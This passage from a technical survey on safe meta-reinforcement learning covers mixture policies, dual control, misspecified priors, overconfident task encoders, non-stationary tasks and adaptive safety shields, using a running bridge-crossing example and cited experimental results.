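In the new task, the agent takes the stored policy $\pi_l$ with the highest predicted reward as its candidate. At the start of each episode, it chooses between this candidate and the safe policy at random:

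$$\pi=\alpha\,\pi_l+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_s .$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero. After each episode, the agent compares its average reward and cost so far with the values predicted for this mixture in the candidate's training task. If the averages differ from the predictions by more than chance and approximation error can explain, the agent discards the candidate and tries the next. If they agree for long enough, the agent raises $\alpha$, eventually to almost 1.

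The first increase has to be small enough to be safe even if the candidate is as bad as possible. If we ignore approximation errors, it is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{v_s}{v_s+2/(1-\gamma)},$$

where $v_s$ is the safe policy's margin below the limit and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a margin of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha_1$ is 1/21, so the agent runs the candidate in about one episode in 21. In those episodes it may follow a policy that is unsafe in this task. Only the mixture has to be feasible, as with the coin-tossing agents under an average budget.

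While $\alpha$ is zero, the agent gathers evidence without extra risk, since it can discard any candidate whose training task predicts a different reward or cost for the safe policy from the one observed. This evidence doesn't help at the doubtful bridge, because the detour earns 4 whether the bridge is sound or rotten. As under posterior sampling, the agent would never test the bridge, because each candidate is near-optimal for one known task. It would have to learn by crossing, and with a limit of 0.05 in each task, it could cross on at most one journey in twenty until it had enough data.

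The safety guarantee assumes that a single policy satisfies the constraint in every task with a margin of at least $\xi$ (the simultaneous Slater condition). This is a strong assumption if different tasks have hazards in different places. The new task must also come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the training set must cover that distribution finely. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\xi=1$, the theorem requires a covering distance below about 0.00065, measured as the largest difference in any reward, cost or transition distribution.

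To find a policy within about $\varepsilon$ of the best, the agent needs on the order of

$$\frac{\mathcal C}{\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5}$$

samples from the new task, ignoring logarithms. Here $\mathcal C$ is the number of tasks needed to cover most of the distribution at the required resolution. It is small when tasks are similar, but grows so fast with the number of ways in which they vary that training may bring little benefit. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound for some task families. It holds even for a learner that can sample any state and action at will and only has to return a feasible policy at the end. On those families, therefore, staying safe during exploration adds at most logarithmic factors, provided that the agent starts with a policy that is safe in every task.

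The experiments used a 7 by 7 grid in which tasks differed only in how often a random move replaced the intended one. Entering an unsafe cell had a cost of 10, and the limit on expected discounted cost was 1.5. The best route went directly to the goal between unsafe areas when random moves were rare, and followed the edge of the grid when they were more frequent. The new algorithm and three baselines started from the same safe policy, and each kept its average cost over ten test tasks within the limit. The new algorithm lost about half as much reward while learning as the best baseline.

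This was an easy case for identifying the task safely. Any policy that is feasible at the highest noise level is feasible at every lower one, so a safe initial policy was simple to compute. Noise also affects every move, so the agent can learn about it while staying far from the unsafe cells. A grid with unsafe cells in unknown places would be a harder test.

### Caution and probing

Control engineers studied the same problem decades before meta-RL. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, gave the name "dual control" to the problem of steering a system while also learning how it responds. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is the idea now called Bayesian reinforcement learning. A simplified version of their example has a state $x$ that the controller wants to keep at zero:

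$$x_{k+1}=x_k+b\,u_k+w_k .$$

The controller chooses the input $u_k$ at no cost, and $w_k$ is random noise with variance 1. The controller doesn't know the gain $b$, the strength and direction of the input's effect, and its belief about $b$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A controller that treats the mean as certain applies $-x/\mu$. One that minimises the expected squared error at the next step applies

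$$u_k=-\frac{\mu\,x_k}{\mu^2+\sigma^2},\qquad\text{and then}\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+u_k^2\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose that $x=1$, $\mu=1$ and $\sigma^2=99$. The first controller applies an input of −1, which reduces the variance to 0.99 but may push the state far from zero. The second applies −0.01, which reduces the variance only to about 98. Its uncertainty keeps its inputs small, and such small inputs barely reduce the uncertainty. Control theorists call this the "turn-off phenomenon", and an agent with a budget of zero at the bridge is stuck in a similar way. But the second controller is cautious because a large input with an uncertain effect increases the expected error, not because it has a safety constraint. It fails to learn because it looks only one step ahead.

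Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, approximate the solution for longer horizons by splitting expected cost into parts. Cost here measures control performance and effort, not harm. The caution part covers uncertainty that the current input can't reduce but whose effect it can magnify. The probing part covers uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions. A larger input now can reduce that remaining uncertainty.

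The method was tested on two-step problems with an unknown gain. In one, the best first input would have been 2.53 if the estimated gain were exact. The method chose 1.33 because the benefit of probing was small compared with the need for caution. The optimum, found by simulation, was 1.63, and a controller that ignored future learning came slightly closer to the optimal cost than the method did. In another problem, the estimated gain was zero, so the controller didn't know which way its input would push the system. Four methods that didn't probe chose an input of zero and had an average cost of 24.10. The probing method chose 2.40 and reduced the cost to 18.70, compared with an optimum of 17.60.

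Probing has no benefit if the controller learns the same amount whatever it does. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes a classic theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse, which says that in linear systems with quadratic costs, acting on the best estimate as if it were certain is optimal if and only if the controller's actions don't affect how uncertain it will be later. This corresponds to the case of free evidence, although an agent facing an irreversible risk may still want to wait for more evidence. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) considers a controller that doesn't know the effect of its input and can't learn it without applying one. The optimal policy adds random variation to its inputs until it has enough data. It has no separate safety limit, and at the bridge, random variation would include untested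 crossings.

### Measuring information per unit of cost

Experiments on safe meta-RL usually report reward and cost, but not how much the agent learned about its task for the risk it took. For instance, the results for CBEETLE and SCARED at different budgets and the return lost to CVaR planning show only how much reward an agent gives up for safety. Moldovan and Abbeel came closer to measuring what the agent learned in their Mars experiment, where they reported how much uncertainty the rover removed at each safety level.

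An experimenter could measure this directly by comparing how far the entropy of the belief falls during adaptation with the cost incurred. The belief at the bridge has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and both testing and crossing reduce it to zero, but testing yields about 36 bits per unit of expected cost and crossing only 3.6. The ratio is infinite for evidence that incurs no cost, so a plot of information gained against cumulative cost would be more useful than a single number. The plot should count only information about what is dangerous, since an agent can learn a lot about where its goal is without becoming any safer.

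A good test would use a finite set of tasks, so that the experimenter could compute the exact belief over tasks from an agent's context, even if the agent doesn't compute one. Each task would come in two versions, one with a harmless clue to where the danger is and one without. Agents would train and adapt under several safety budgets, from zero to unlimited. If safety slows learning only when gathering evidence is risky, the budget should hardly affect how long agents take to identify the task when the clue is present, and agents with a budget near zero should rarely identify it when the clue is absent.

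## When the belief is wrong or the task changes

A safety filter and a planner that guards against the worst 20% of cases both take the probability of staying safe from the agent's belief, so both can approve a dangerous action if that belief is wrong. Li and colleagues assume that each task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks and stays fixed throughout the episode. But the agent may face a task it never considered, its encoder may produce a confident belief before the evidence justifies one, or the task may change while the belief still describes the old one.

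### A bridge of a third kind

Bayes' rule updates each task's probability by multiplying it, so a task that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose some bridges have sound planks but a loose anchor, so they pass the agent's test and then collapse under the agent's full weight. An agent whose belief covers only sound and rotten bridges tests such a bridge, becomes certain that it is sound, and falls. Pessimism about the task doesn't help, because the adversary in CVaR can only multiply a task's probability by up to $1/\alpha$, which leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

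An observation may also have zero probability under every task in the belief. The denominator of Bayes' rule is then zero and the posterior is undefined, so an exact planner can at least detect the problem. A neural encoder provides no such signal because it outputs a Gaussian for any context.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study the milder case of a prior whose probabilities are somewhat off. Their agent chooses among options for $H$ steps by posterior sampling, with a new draw at each step. It uses a prior $P'$, but the tasks really come from $P$. Its expected total reward differs from what the correct prior would have earned by at most

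$$2H^2\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,P')\cdot B.$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to the same event, and $B$ is the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of two options. With $B=1$ and a distance of 0.01, the bound over ten steps is 2, while the most an agent could lose is 10. Over fifty steps, the bound and the maximum loss are both 50. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the factor $H^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

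Over a very long run, an agent can recover if its prior gives the true task any nonzero probability, a condition known as a "grain of truth". If each observation is three times as likely under the true task as under the alternatives, thirteen observations raise the true task's probability from one in a million to more than a half. But Simchowitz and colleagues point out that many applications end too soon for this. An agent that learns from falls also can't safely fall thirteen times.

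The bound is also less informative about harm than about reward, because it is an average over tasks. A prior that leaves out a task with a probability of 1 in 100 is only 0.01 away from the truth, yet the agent has no protection in that task. In addition, the bound covers only algorithms whose choices change gradually with the belief, and a filter's choices change abruptly. With a threshold of 0.95, a change in the belief from 0.949 to 0.951 switches the agent from testing the bridge to crossing it.

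### An encoder that is sure too soon

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.8 that the bridge is sound, but the encoder reports 0.99. A filter with a threshold of 0.95 allows the crossing, and the agent falls one time in five, twenty times as often as it predicts. With an accurate belief, it would have tested the bridge first, at a risk of 0.02. A limit of 0.05 on the CVaR of cost over the worst 20% of cases also allows the crossing, because the adversary can raise the reported 0.01 chance of a rotten bridge only to 0.05, which equals the limit.

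de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, found signs of such overconfidence in recurrent agents like RL². These agents summarise the context in a single hidden vector, with no measure of uncertainty. The team added one after training by fitting a Gaussian around the vector, whose width depends on how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in it. The Gaussians were narrow, as if the agent were nearly sure of its task, but they did not converge to a stable distribution. de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian approximation doesn't fully fit agents that weren't trained to be Bayesian, so the exact widths are uncertain.

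PEARL's product of Gaussians can become overconfident because it counts repeated information as new evidence. If 25 transitions each contribute a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the product has a standard deviation of 0.2, even if the robot stood still and all 25 contained the same information. Training can teach the encoder to output very wide Gaussians for uninformative transitions, but only for the kinds it has seen.

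Theoretical work sometimes assumes that the encoder is accurate. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that predictions based on the inferred context are always within a small distance of those based on the true task. This can't hold at the doubtful bridge, where the approach road looks the same in both tasks. The model makes the same prediction in both, and that prediction can't be close to both a certain fall and a certain safe crossing. On the paper's scale, completely different predictions are 2 apart, so the error in at least one task is 1 or more. The resulting bound on a policy's value is therefore weakest just before the most dangerous decision.

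### Yesterday's bridge

A belief about a fixed task gives old evidence as much weight as new. Suppose the agent gets a report on the bridge every morning, each correct with probability 0.9. The reports read "sound" for ten days, and then the bridge rots. Each "rotten" report cancels one "sound" report, so the filter keeps allowing the crossing until the tenth "rotten" report.

The agent can avoid this by including change in its model. If it assumes that a sound bridge rots with probability 0.01 each day, its belief that the bridge is sound is never above 0.99 before a report, and a single "rotten" report lowers it to 0.92 or less, which is too low for the agent to cross. If the reports stop, even a belief of 1 falls below 0.95 after six days, and the agent has to test again. However, it keeps testing bridges that are still sound, and somebody has to estimate how fast bridges rot.

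### A second check from domain knowledge

An early response to unreliable beliefs was to add a check that doesn't use the context. *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced CASRL, an algorithm for tasks that change from one episode to the next. It predicts the next state by adding a correction to the output of a prior model trained in a simulator without disturbances. A second network infers a latent variable from the context and supplies the correction.

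To choose an action, CASRL simulates many possible trajectories for each candidate plan and scores the plan by the CVaR of its return. It subtracts a large penalty for each step at which the predicted chance of leaving the safe region exceeds a limit, which was zero in the experiments. It then repeats the safety check with the prior model alone, so this second check is unaffected if the encoder infers the wrong task. Because unsafe data are rare, CASRL also includes the unsafe transitions in each training batch among those the network has to predict. This reduced prediction errors in unsafe regions without increasing them elsewhere.

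In the first experiment, a cart had to swing up a pole while keeping its angle between −10° and 225°. The pole's length and mass and the cart's mass were all 0.6 (metres or kilograms) during pre-training, and each then varied between 0.2 and 1.0 from episode to episode. In the second, a robot arm had to bring medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient, whose head moved and turned at random speeds. Over ten training runs, CASRL had fewer violations and higher returns than a version of MAML. The check with the prior model greatly reduced violations, especially early in training, and lowered returns only slightly.

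After training, most of CASRL's violations on the cart-pole occurred at the extremes of its training range, where the dynamics differ most from the prior model. The second check is therefore least accurate for unusual tasks. An encoder is also most likely to misidentify these tasks, so the two checks may fail together. Chen and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the safe region in advance, so CASRL would not help with hidden obstacles.

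### Forecasting the next task

If tasks change in a regular way, an agent can try to predict the next one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) presents LILAC, which forecasts the latent variable of the coming task but has no safety constraint. LILAC performed worse when tasks changed than when they stayed the same, probably because its forecasts were imprecise.

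LILAC+, from Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, uses forecasts to set safety limits. It compares how fast the context is about to change with how fast the agent can adapt, which it estimates from the largest recent change that the agent handled without a fallback. If the ratio $\rho$ of the two speeds is above 1, LILAC+ tightens its constraints. It doesn't slow the agent's adaptation. It makes the agent more careful when adaptation may come too late. The cost allowed at the next step is roughly

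$$\frac{B_t}{N_t}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R_t+\beta\max(0,\rho-1)},$$

where $B_t$ is the remaining budget, $N_t$ the number of steps left, $R_t$ the predicted risk, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. If a budget of 10 has to last 100 steps, the allowance starts at 0.1. With $\alpha=1$, $R_t=1$, $\beta=2$ and $\rho=1.5$, it drops to 0.033.

In a simulation of a car merging onto a motorway, an unconstrained agent had 165.10 violations on average and a reward of 177.56. An agent with fixed constraints had 4.76 violations and a reward of 119.48, while LILAC+ had 1.55 violations and a reward of 109.70. Compared with fixed constraints, LILAC+ cut violations by two-thirds and reward by 8%. But LILAC+'s detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when the belief is wrong. Tomashevskiy lists inaccurate detection and abrupt, unfamiliar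 changes among the ways the method can fail.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) infers the context from the first steps of each episode and forecasts the contexts of later episodes. Around each forecast it draws a region large enough to have contained a chosen share of recent contexts. The car may make a manoeuvre only if a pessimistic estimate of its distance from other vehicles is acceptable for every context sampled from that region. The table shows what each part contributed when the context had a 30% chance of changing between episodes.

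| Version | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Constraint based on context | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| With forecasts | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| With forecasts and allowance for error | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

Forecasting removed about a quarter of the remaining collisions. Allowing for error in the forecasts removed nine-tenths of the rest, and so accounted for most of the benefit at this stage. However, the contexts were of familiar kinds and changed only between episodes.

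The method guarantees that the car keeps its distance for $n$ steps with probability at least $1-\alpha-nq$. Here $\alpha$ is the probability that the true context lies outside the region, and $q$ is the probability that the car is closer to another vehicle than estimated at a given step. With $\alpha=0.05$, $q=0.01$ and $n=10$, this lower bound is 85%. With $n=100$ it is negative, so the method no longer guarantees any level of safety.

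Another approach is to limit how fast the belief itself changes. *Context-Based Meta Reinforcement Learning for Robust and Adaptable Peg-in-Hole Assembly Tasks* (2024) applies this to a robot that must find a hole whose position is off by more than the 4 mm it trained for. As the robot retrains its encoder on the new task, a penalty discourages large jumps in the belief, to prevent unpredictable movements. This protects against a misleading observation but also delays the response to an accurate one. In the bridge example, an agent should react immediately to evidence of rot but only slowly to evidence of safety.

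### Margins based on past errors

An adaptive shield from Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, measures prediction errors during the task and allows for them. The tasks differ in hidden physical parameters such as friction and mass. A "function encoder" predicts the next state as a weighted sum of learned functions:

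$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ stay fixed after training. In a new task, the agent fits the weights $b_i$ to the transitions it has observed, and these weights serve as its description of the task. Near a hazard, the shield predicts where each of several proposed actions would lead. It subtracts a margin for error from the predicted distance to the hazard and allows only actions for which the result is positive. If no result is positive, the agent takes the action with the highest one.

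The margin comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to bound the next one. With 100 recorded errors and an allowed failure rate of 2%, the margin is the 99th smallest error. If the next error is statistically like the recorded ones, it stays within the margin at least 98% of the time. An agent's later states depend on its earlier actions, so this condition doesn't strictly hold. Kwon and colleagues therefore update the margin as new errors come in, and their theorem assumes that the margin stays calibrated. Under that assumption, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most $\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure rate and $\bar\epsilon$ is how often the shield finds no safe action. With $\delta=0.02$ and $\bar\epsilon=0.05$, that is about 7%.

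For the first 100 steps of each episode, the agent collects errors without applying the margin. It knows least about its task during these steps, yet a violation on every one would not affect a long-run average. Past errors are also informative only about situations like those the agent has already met. The agent's predictions are perfect on the road to the doubtful bridge whether the bridge is sound or rotten, so the margin shrinks to zero just before the crossing.

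The experiments tested two simulated robots on four navigation tasks each, with hidden parameters outside the training range. The parameters were scaled by 0.3 to 1.7 in training and by 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in testing. Combined with a training penalty on risky actions, the shield gave a consistently good balance of return and safety in the test range, but more detailed results were less consistent. The shielded agent had a lower violation rate than the base algorithm in 6 of the 8 combinations of robot and task with 5 proposed actions, 4 with 10, 2 with 20 and 7 with 50. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lack of a pattern to random sampling and prediction errors.

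They also found that giving an algorithm the task's true parameters isn't enough to keep the cost down. Six conventional algorithms received these parameters as input, but the total cost for one robot still rose from 18.0 to 38.4 when the parameters varied between episodes instead of staying fixed.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) relies on proofs instead of a learned belief. Its shield computes bounds on the unknown parameters from noisy observations. Each bound is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ if the noise has the assumed distribution.

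### Trusting the belief or keeping a safeguard

Researchers who rely on a well-trained belief can reply that a fixed safeguard also depends on a belief, the designer's. In the two driving studies, fixed constraints led to 3 and 32 times as many violations as adaptive ones. But the adaptive methods had good information about the context. When that information is wrong, adaptive methods can lead to more violations than fixed ones, as happened with Hu and colleagues' self-driving car when the person crossing the road moved in ways the car had ruled out.

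Suppose the agent in the bridge example must always test the bridge before crossing, whatever its encoder's estimate of the probability that the bridge will hold. If an estimate of 0.99 is accurate, this rule reduces expected reward from 9.9 to 8.94 and the probability of a fall from 0.01 to 0.001, so the agent gives up about 107 units of reward for each fall prevented. If the true probability is 0.8, it gives up only 1.1 units per fall prevented. If one in ten estimates of 0.99 is overconfident in this way and the rest are accurate, it gives up about 34. Whether the safeguard is worth having therefore depends largely on how often the encoder is overconfident, which none of these experiments measured.

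The case for a safeguard is stronger when the potential harm is severe, because the operator usually doesn't know how accurate the belief is in a new environment. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" and recommend using their shield as one layer among several. The belief can still guide the agent's choice among the actions the safeguard allows.

A direct test of the belief's calibration would add up the predicted risks of all the actions that the filter approved and compare the total with the number of violations. If the agent crosses 1,000 bridges at a predicted risk of 0.01 each, ten falls would be consistent with a calibrated belief and 200 would not. The test has to include the actions that caused no violation, because even a perfectly calibrated report of 0.99 is wrong one time in a hundred, and every violation would look like a mistake if examined alone.

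With a finite family of tasks, the experimenter could also compute the exact belief just before each violation. If the encoder was more confident than the exact belief, it needs better training. If the exact belief had also ruled out the true task, the prior was too narrow or the task had changed, and a better encoder would not have helped. If the exact belief agreed with the encoder and included the true task, the violation was a risk that the safety limit allowed. The test should include tasks from outside the training range and task changes in the middle of an episode. Finding that most violations came from overconfident encoders would favour improving the belief, while finding many violations in tasks that the exact belief had ruled out would favour a safeguard that doesn't depend on the belief.
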